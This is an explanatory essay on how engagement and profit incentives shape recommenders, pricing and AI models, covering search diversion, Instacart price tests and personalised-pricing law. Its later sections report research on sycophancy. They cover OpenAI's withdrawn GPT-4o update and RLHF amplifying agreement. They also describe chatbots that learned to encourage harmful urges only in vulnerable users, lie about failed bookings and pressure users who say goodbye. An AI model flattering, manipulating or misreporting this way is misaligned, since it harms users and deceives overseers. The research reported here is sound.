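Companies have been building systems that optimise over longer periods. RecoMind uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a whole session. In an A/B test on a video platform, it increased the number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. However, it has little opportunity to learn how to change people's tastes over months. It trains on a simulator built from the existing short-horizon model, each simulated session ends when the user leaves, and it tracks only the latest items and the user's reactions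 to them. It could learn that watching one video makes people want to watch another, but not that a genre gradually becomes a habit.

Other projects at Pinterest optimize for longer-term behavior. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test, with about 12 million users in each group, of a ranking that predicts whether people will return to items they have saved. The ranking raised clicks on saved items by 0.95% to 1.42%. Someone who returns to a saved recipe probably wanted it, so a return looks like a better proxy for welfare than an immediate click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a ranking that takes later actions into account. Tests on 1.5% of home-feed traffic over three to four weeks found gains in several measures, including total time spent.

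The deployed system most like the two-item example comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how it uses reinforcement learning to develop the relationship between a viewer and a creator, from a click to a proper view, a follow and finally a gift, which brings in money. Gifts make up only about 0.01% of the training examples, so the system uses the more common early steps to help it learn what leads to a gift. In A/B tests, it increased engagement and revenue.

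This system is rewarded for moving a user from one state to another. That isn't harmful in itself, since many fans are happy to support a musician they like. But the reward for a gift is 1 whether it comes from a contented fan or from a lonely person who can't afford it. If lonely people are easier to move towards giving, the reward favors learning what works on them. Language models trained on users' reactions raise the same concern.

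Li and colleagues describe their results as higher user satisfaction, but clicks, follows and gifts are measures of engagement. Better retention doesn't establish satisfaction either. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that people may return out of habit or compulsion. A planner that had hooked its users would therefore also improve retention.

The closest thing to direct evidence from a live platform is a large randomised field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). The platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. Users behaved differently during the campaign, and the recommender updated its estimates of their preferences from that behaviour and changed what it showed them. Their engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The paper argues, based partly on shifts in the categories people saw, that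 the recommender's learning contributed to this, beyond any persuasive or novelty effect of the campaign.

The experiment shows that a deployed system can turn a brief change in behaviour into a lasting one without anyone intending it. People designed the campaign and the recommender only learned from the response, so the experiment doesn't show a system seeking out such changes. The rise in engagement also doesn't show whether users were worse off. The paper suggests that similar interventions could help platforms discover tastes people already have and match them with better content. If so, some of the lasting engagement may have been good for users.

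## How do operators steer choices and test prices for profit?

Supermarkets put milk and bread at the back so that customers walk past everything else. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) starts from designs like this and offers a theory of why an operator that knows what its users want may not take them straight to it. In this theory, the operator earns more if users look at something else first, even if they have good self-control and accurate beliefs.

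### Why an operator diverts search

In Hagiu and Jullien's model, an operator gives users access to two shops. A visit to a user's favourite shop is worth $u_H$ to them, and a visit to the other is worth less, $u_L$. Each visit also takes time and effort worth $c$, which varies from person to person. The operator knows which shop each user prefers, but users can't tell the shops apart until they have visited one. The operator sends a share $q$ of users to their favourite first and diverts the rest to the other shop.

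Users with search costs below $u_L$ visit both shops whatever the operator does. The others stop once they find their favourite, so diverting them produces an extra visit. They come at all only if they expect to gain, which requires

$$c\le\frac{u_H+(1-q)\,u_L}{2-q}$$

The right-hand side falls as the operator diverts more people, so those with the highest search costs stay away. Let $r_1$ be the operator's average revenue from a visit to a user's favourite shop and $r_2$ its average revenue from a visit to the other one. Starting from honest advice ($q=1$), a little diversion pays if

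$$r_2\,[F(u_H)-F(u_L)]>r_1\,(u_H-u_L)\,f(u_H)$$

where $F(c)$ is the share of users with search costs up to $c$, and $f$ is the corresponding density. The left side is the revenue from extra visits and the right side is the revenue lost when people stay away. If search costs are evenly spread, the condition is just $r_2>r_1$. Hagiu and Jullien think this is common, because popular shops attract the crowds and can therefore negotiate low fees, which leaves the operator to make its money from the less popular ones.

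The same trade-off applies to a ranking. Suppose an online shop can put either of two pairs of headphones first, and customers buy whichever they see first. The better pair leaves a customer $40 better off and earns the shop a $5 commission. The worse pair leaves the customer $20 better off and earns the shop $10. The shop has 1,000 potential customers, and the value of their alternatives to using it is spread evenly between $0 and $40. The customers know how often the shop puts the worse pair first.

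| How often the worse pair comes first | Customers who come | Shop's commission | Customers' total gain over their alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| 25% of the time | 875 | $5,469 | $15,313 |
| 50% | 750 | $5,625 | $11,250 |
| 75% | 625 | $5,469 | $7,813 |
| Always | 500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The shop earns the most when it puts the worse pair first half the time. Its income is then 12.5% higher than with honest advice, and its customers' gain is 44% lower. If it did this more often, it would lose more income from departing customers than the higher commission brings in.

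How much the shop steers customers depends on what they know and what alternatives they have. If they never noticed the steering, all 1,000 would keep coming, and the shop would always show the worse pair and earn $10,000. It would do the same if nobody had an alternative worth more than $20, because everybody would come anyway.

Suspicious customers who can't check the ranking expect the worse pair, because the shop has no reason to limit its steering once they have arrived. Half of them stay away, so the shop earns $5,000, less than if it could prove that it steers only half the time. Hagiu and Jullien likewise find that an operator benefits from committing publicly to the quality of its recommendations.

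Diversion can help users indirectly. When a shop gets more visitors who prefer its rival, it has to cut its prices to sell to them, and Hagiu and Jullien show that an operator may divert search partly to induce these price cuts. With a later model in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, Hagiu and Jullien (2013) find that charging users for access weakens the incentive to divert them. But in the earlier paper, they find that a fixed fee usually reduces diversion without eliminating it. The problem can also arise without outside sellers. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Inflated Recommendations*, show that under some conditions a monopolist selling its own product will recommend it in ways that reduce welfare.

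### Google, Amazon and Spotify

The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Google showed that service at or near the top. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average on page four, while the ten results on the first page get about 95% of clicks. After Google changed its results, traffic to some rivals fell suddenly, by 85% in Britain and by up to 92% in Germany. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

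Google argued that shoppers would rather go straight to a product than to another comparison site. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had accepted a similar argument in 2013, when it closed its own investigation because the changes could plausibly have improved Google's results. The European figures show that rivals lost visitors, but not whether shoppers got worse or more expensive products.

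The FTC's 2023 lawsuit against Amazon is closer to Hagiu and Jullien's theory. The FTC and 17 states allege that Amazon ranked its own products above ones it knew were better, and crowded its search results with irrelevant adverts. According to the complaint, Amazon staff called these adverts "defects", and Jeff Bezos, the company's founder, told executives to accept more of them to increase advertising profits. Amazon replied that the challenged practices had given customers more choice, lower prices and faster delivery.

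Independent evidence supports part of the complaint. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay used a browser extension to record what shoppers saw, and found that Amazon's own brands ranked higher than similar products. The boost was 30% to 60% as large as the boost for sponsored products. The researchers could compare products only on features they could observe, so some of the boost may reflect other qualities that shoppers value.

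Record labels and artists can pay Spotify for promotion by accepting lower royalties. In a programme called Discovery Mode, they choose songs for Spotify to favour in features such as Radio and Autoplay, and Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties from the resulting streams. Spotify says that this choice is only one of many signals behind its recommendations and that it stops pushing songs that listeners don't like. That limits the harm to any one listener, and an unknown musician may gain an audience without paying upfront. But Spotify still has a reason to prefer the discounted song when two songs suit a listener about equally well, even though many of its users pay for a subscription.

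Franck and Peitz note that users often can't tell why an item appears first, so in practice the loss of trust that limits steering in the headphones example may come late or not at all.

### Price tests as exploration

An operator can also take more of the user's gain by raising the price. To learn how much people are willing to pay, it can treat each price as an option in a bandit problem.

Suppose a shop buys peanut butter for $3 a jar and sells it for $4. It shows 1,000 randomly chosen shoppers the usual price and another 1,000 a price of $5. At $4, 600 people buy a jar and the shop makes a profit of $600. At $5, 500 people buy one and it makes $1,000. During the test, 500 people pay an extra $1 each and about 100 go without a jar they would have bought at $4.

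The shop then charges everybody $5. If 100,000 shoppers a year see that price, 50,000 of them pay an extra $1 and 10,000 go without. As with the video app that maximises watch time, most of the harm comes from the operator using what it learned, and only a small part comes from the test itself.

A test can also benefit shoppers. If only 250 people had bought the peanut butter at $5, the shop would have made $500 and kept the lower price. A shop already charging $5 would have learned that it should cut its price.

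### The Instacart investigation

In September 2025, researchers tested whether Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform, showed people different prices for the same food. Groundwork Collaborative wrote *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) with the non-profit Consumer Reports, as part of a project with the media organisation More Perfect Union. The report describes five tests at three Safeway and two Target stores. Volunteers joined a video call or met in a conference room, put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets at the same time, and took screenshots of the prices. The analysis covers 193 of the 437 people who took part, because many of the files were incomplete or wrong.

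About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C. had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. A full basket at a Safeway in Seattle cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, and on average basket totals differed by about 7%.

Some shoppers saw the same price but a different discount. At one Safeway, everybody could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. A seller could use this variation to learn how much a discount's apparent size affects sales, although the researchers couldn't establish its purpose.

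Groundwork Collaborative calculates that these differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a family spends on groceries, so it is roughly the gap between always getting the cheapest basket and always getting the most expensive one. If Instacart assigns prices at random, few families would stay at either extreme for a year.

The tests also can't show whether the experiments raised or lowered prices overall. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, $4.89, which is consistent with that being the normal price and the rest getting discounts. But in North Canton, Ohio, nearly 63% saw one of the two lowest basket totals. Without knowing what each store would have charged without the experiment, it's impossible to tell who paid extra and who got a discount.

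Instacart replied that ten retailers were running short, randomised tests, that most customers saw the standard price, and that the tests used no personal or demographic data. Consistent with the last claim, the researchers found no significant link between prices and shoppers' age, sex, race, income or past use of Instacart, but with only 193 shoppers they could easily have missed a small difference. Instacart also said that brands advertising on its platform may use data on people's behaviour to decide which discounts to offer.

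Instacart also said that retailers set their own prices. But Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had copied Target's public prices, added its own charge, and been testing how large that charge should be. In that case, Instacart was experimenting on users to set its own margin.

Instacart had advertised its pricing software as a way for grocers to increase sales by 1% to 3% and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. Its website said that "end shoppers are not aware" of the experiments, but shoppers became aware of them after the investigation. Fortune (2025) reported that the programme was meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay. On 22 December 2025, Instacart said it was ending the programme. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, the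 company stopped offering grocers the technology to charge different shoppers different prices for the same goods. Retailers can still test prices by varying them between stores, an older method in which everyone at the same store sees the same price.

### Prices based on personal data

A shop can learn from a randomised test how shoppers respond on average. It can also use personal data to predict how a particular shopper will respond, and charge that person accordingly. This is called personalised pricing or, by its critics, surveillance pricing.

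Shoppers don't always lose when a shop charges different people different prices. Suppose a shop with no competitors buys an item for $3, and four people would pay at most $6.50, $5.50, $4.50 and $4 for it. The last two are students.

| What the shop knows | Prices | Shop's profit | Shoppers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall demand | $5.50 for everyone; two people buy | $5.00 | $1.00 |
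| Who is a student | $5.50, or $4 for students | $7.00 | $1.50 |
| The most each person would pay | $6.50, $5.50, $4.50 and $4 | $8.50 | $0 |

A little information lets the shop sell to students without cutting its price for everyone else, and one of the students pays less than the item is worth to them. With full information, the shop takes the whole gain. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) similarly concludes from the limited research that consumers are less likely to benefit as personalised pricing becomes more sophisticated. Real sellers know less than the shop in the last row and usually face competitors, but competition doesn't fully protect consumers. The FTC cites a finding by Rhodes and Zhou (2024) that consumers can be worse off when only some companies can personalise prices than when all or none can.

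It is unclear how often companies use personal data to set prices. The FTC ordered eight companies to provide information in July 2024, and its *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (2025) describes staff's early findings on firms that supply pricing tools to retailers. The FTC says these tools can draw on a person's precise location, browsing history and even mouse movements on a page. The findings are good evidence of what sellers can do, but much weaker evidence of what they charge. Groundwork Collaborative says the Trump administration later shelved the investigation, and in August 2026 the FTC still described the extent of the practice as poorly understood.

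In that statement, the FTC proposes to treat undisclosed personalised pricing as likely to be unfair or deceptive wherever people reasonably expect everyone to see the same price. Sellers would need to disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for it and the types of data used. The examples include a grocer that charges more for milk because a customer has several children, and a ride-hailing company that charges more because a customer doesn't have a rival's app installed. The FTC says it can't ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. *FTC warns retailers about AI-powered personalized pricing* (Broderick, 2026) reports that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, repeated this point in October. The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) recommends that the agency go beyond disclosure and limit harmful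 uses of personal data.

### Labels and bans

Several states have gone further than the FTC. The table shows the main rules on personalised prices as of 2 September 2026, according to *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

| State | Rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Sellers must label prices that an algorithm sets using personal data | 10 November 2025 |
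| Maryland | Large food shops and food delivery services may not use personal data to charge an individual more for untaxed food | 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and food delivery services may not personalise prices; other online sellers must generally label increases | 1 July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Nobody may use personal data to vary the price of groceries, including household goods | 1 August 2027 |

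New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 to replace the state's label with a ban, but the governor had not signed it by 2 September. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Seattle's ban became law in October and that New York City's council approved one by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Companies including Uber argued against the city's bill, according to *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (Tissera, 2026).

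New York's label reads "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". It doesn't show which data the seller used or whether the price went up or down, and Groundwork Collaborative doubts that shoppers can do much with it. Connecticut's wording is more useful because it shows that the price has increased. The FTC's proposed disclosure would be more useful still, since a shopper who knows that a price depends on past purchases from the same account could log out and check the price again.

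Bans raise the question of what counts as an increase, because a shop that charges students $4 and everyone else $5.50 can call the $1.50 difference a surcharge or a discount. All the bans in the table allow some discounts. New Jersey and Connecticut require many of these discounts to have public, uniform terms, which makes it harder to disguise an individual price as a special offer. Maryland's exceptions are broader, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) notes that they cover temporary discounts meant to keep existing customers.

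Enforcement also differs. Shoppers in New Jersey can sue for three times their losses, but the Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear how a court would calculate a loss. The court would presumably have to work out what the shopper would have paid if the price had been set without personal data. In Maryland, only the attorney general's office can act, and it must first give the company 45 days to fix the problem.

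Most of these rules apply only when a seller uses personal data. If Instacart's tests were random, as it says, neither New York's label requirement nor Maryland's ban would have applied to them. The shopper who saw eggs for $4.79 while someone else saw them for $3.99 would have had no right to know about the test.

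## Why do assistants trained on user reactions learn to please?

An operator that trains an assistant on users' reactions first has to decide which reaction to count. Meta's researchers chose the hearts that people can leave on answers from Meta AI, the company's assistant. They wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025).

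Meta checked whether these reactions reflected satisfaction by looking at whether users came back. Users whose share of answers with hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Meta picked hearts partly because they predicted retention. The link between hearts and retention may not be causal, since people who already like the assistant may both leave hearts and return.

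The researchers then trained a reward model on a million answers to predict which ones would get a heart. Only about one answer in a thousand does, so they added more answers with hearts until these made up a tenth of the data. People tend to leave hearts in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often to end a conversation warmly. The reward model gave high scores to encouraging answers and farewells. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down an answer that rightly refused a request.

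Finally, they trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on hearts. Every version had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as predicted from paid annotators' choices, and 0.3 on safety. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight on hearts: 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
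| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers, and it came with a 16% lower helpfulness score. The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The rise in "bye" came from the training data, where messages containing the word were twice as likely as others to get a heart. The version with the most weight on hearts began to end conversations for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", and repeatedly said goodbye when a user typed gibberish. Hearts were a bad proxy here, because neither the user nor Meta benefits when an assistant says goodbye too early.

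### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI began withdrawing the update completely on 28 April.

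In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the problem worse, it says, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version.

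Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Engineers had made many candidate versions of ChatGPT, and one known internally as HH stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH went too far in prolonging conversations and praising users.

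The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, although some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI gave good figures from its users more weight than doubts from its own staff.

Users complained at once. When one of them asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI went back to its March version. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the last couple of updates, which included the March one, had been too sycophantic. Hundreds of millions of people therefore went on using a model with a milder form of the same fault.

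The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Case reports can't show how many of these crises would have happened anyway. The crises can't be blamed mainly on HH, which was available for only a few days.

### What OpenAI changed, and its target for daily users

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. A team of psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting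 mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. ChatGPT also began to suggest breaks during long sessions.

These changes make it harder for a sycophantic model to pass review, but OpenAI can still train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and judge a model by how many users return.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to four employees, he wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI says that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return because ChatGPT is useful.

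That is often true, and a target for daily users doesn't by itself harm anyone. But, as with feeds, people may also return out of habit or dependence. OpenAI had some reason to worry about this, because its study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show whether the heavy use or the poor outcomes came first, since lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more.

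### Do people prefer answers that flatter them?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often assistants take the user's side. Across 11 models available in 2025, the assistants endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

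They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to either support or criticise them. Those with the supportive chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined disputes. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the advice came from a human significantly changed these judgements.

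In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated the supportive chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. An operator that trained on these ratings, or kept whichever version brought more people back, would end up with the supportive chatbot, which left people less willing to apologise.

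In the live experiment, however, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the gap between the groups could come partly from harsh criticism making people more contrite. Many people would also reasonably prefer support to a chatbot that condemns them whatever they say. The conflicts were ambiguous too, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments with imagined disputes are better evidence on this point, because their critical replies matched the community's verdict. All three experiments measured people's intentions rather than their actions.

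### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Suppose people prefer agreeable answers only slightly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn that slight preference into a strong habit. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for training an assistant with a reward model.) If $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the assistant gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before training, then the ideal result of training is

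$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high scores.

Now take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let $p$ be the share that agree before training and $p_\beta$ the share afterwards. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores $\Delta$ more than every correcting one, and

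$$\frac{p_\beta}{1-p_\beta}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\beta\Delta}$$

If raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, a reward model trained on their choices will have $\Delta\approx0.5$. The table shows the consequences.

| Agrees before training | After weak training (β = 1) | After strong training (β = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 41% | 76% |
| 1% of the time | 1.6% | 6.9% |

An assistant that was unsure before training ends up agreeing with the error three times out of four, even though raters only mildly preferred agreement. One that almost always corrected the error changes much less. If raters instead preferred corrections by the same margin, strong training would cut agreement from 30% to about 5%.

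Comparing average scores can mislead when scores vary within each group. Suppose all corrections score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth is charming enough to score 4. Corrections have the higher average, and very weak training (β = 0.1) reduces agreement from 30% to 29%. But stronger training (β = 1) favors the few charming answers so heavily that agreement rises to 50%. An operator that tested only very weak training could wrongly conclude that its reward model was safe.

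Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion to each, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question. Public reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. As the theory predicts, choosing the best-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The researchers propose cancelling the effect by subtracting just enough from the score of agreeing answers, which is 0.5 in the table's example. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, because a model may learn during training to evade an unreliable one.

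### Where does the tendency come from?

Models can also become sycophantic before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of their development, using three measures of sycophancy. Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers before they begin preference training. After this imitation stage, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

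Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data is more to blame than people's preferences. It is puzzling, then, that one of the models, OLMo 3, began agreeing with users more often on questions of opinion after preference training had finished. Its rate of agreement rose from 82% to 94% during a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating deference to a suggestion and giving in to an objection as the same behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even models that had learned only to predict text moved towards an answer suggested by someone in the prompt, and a professor's suggestion moved them more than an unreliable person's. But these models largely kept their answer if the user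 then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training gave in more often.

All these models learned from prepared datasets, not from live users' reactions. The findings therefore show that an assistant can be sycophantic without a thumbs-up signal, but they don't rule out that the signal OpenAI added to GPT-4o contributed to its sycophancy.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), used three public datasets in which people compare answers to check whether the preferred answer agreed more with the user. In a set of crowdworkers' judgements, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment,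 which sampled people from five countries. Often the user was right, so an agreeable answer was also a good one.

The paper also examines automated judges, language models that score answers during training in place of people. The researchers asked a model to write scoring rules for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on rules that emphasised such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for one trained on rules that emphasised their opposites. The difference was modest, and the researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to produce one, while 20 random values had mixed effects.

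The researchers produced a larger increase without any training, by putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were fictional, so these figures don't show how often this happens in practice, but OpenAI also found cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse.

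### When only a few users reward bad advice

An assistant that knows something about its users can also flatter only those who reward it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Meta's Llama on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs again. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage these urges within a few rounds of training, even though it had been safety-trained and behaved well at first.

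The researchers then made only 2% of users vulnerable, describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and had the rest reward sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the harmful behaviour of the 2% and to advise everyone else properly. It still did so when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

Suppose vulnerable users give a thumbs-up to 90% of encouraging answers and 40% of sound ones, while other users approve of 10% of encouraging answers and 70% of sound ones. An assistant would then get the most approval by encouraging vulnerable users and giving other users sound answers.

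| What the chatbot does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 69.4% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable 2% | 70.4% |

An operator watching average approval would see it rise by one percentage point. Standard tests would be little help either, because in Williams and colleagues' experiments, benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and showed none for the chatbot that targeted 2% of users.

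Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the benchmark scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a flight-booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

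The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, as in the simulations of feeds, so these experiments don't show how many real users would reward harmful advice. Training on paid annotators' judgements carries less risk of such targeting, because the assistant usually has no information about the person rating its answer.

### Companion chatbots

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends, partners or fictional characters. Chai, one of these apps, has published its method for making its chatbots more engaging. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on millions of their replies. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. The chatbot then wrote several possible replies to each message, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

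In A/B tests, this approach lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. Irvine and colleagues reason that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it longer and return more often. As with feeds, though, using it more doesn't mean they are better off.

Chai's scoring rule also counts the last message of every conversation as a failure, even a kind "good night" to someone who needs to sleep. It rewards any message that gets a reply, even if the user is only repeating that they have to go. At Meta, by contrast, users responded to goodbyes with hearts, and the assistant said goodbye too often.

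In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, exchange a few messages and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. They sorted the manipulative replies into six types. Some chatbots suggested that leaving would hurt them, some pressed the user with questions, and some carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

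It isn't clear from the replies how the tactics arose. A company might have written them into a chatbot's instructions or rewarded them in training, or the chatbot might have picked them up from fiction, where lovers often beg each other to stay. Chai's chatbot had been trained on novels before it was rewarded for engagement. But a company that rewards continued conversation has a reason to keep such tactics wherever they came from.

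OpenAI's staff began debating this risk in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using the company's technology and many users were falling in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

### Commercial motive or faulty feedback?

Sycophancy would exist without any commercial motive. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments made no money for the chatbot's owner, and they still preferred the chatbot that took their side. OLMo 3 comes from a non-profit research institute, and it was sycophantic before anyone trained it on preferences. The unwanted goodbyes from Meta's model were plainly a mistake.

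Operators choose whose feedback to use, partly for commercial reasons. User reactions such as hearts and thumbs-up cost nothing to collect, and they come from the people an operator wants to bring back. They may also be more biased than independent ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it.

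The datasets Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined offer some support. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own prompts. When those prompts made false claims about moral or personal matters, the visitors favoured agreement by 23 points. Crowdworkers who only imagined having written such prompts favoured it by 3 points, and participants in Community Alignment leaned slightly towards disagreement. The datasets also differ in many other ways, so comparing them is far from a proper test.

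An operator's motives matter most once it knows about the error. OpenAI withdrew HH within days because users hated it, so fixing the model was good for both the company and its users. Milder flattery is harder for an operator to give up, because people like it and come back for it, often without noticing that it is flattery. An operator that removes it may lose visits to a rival that doesn't, and if it also sells advertising, it would lose revenue from those visits.

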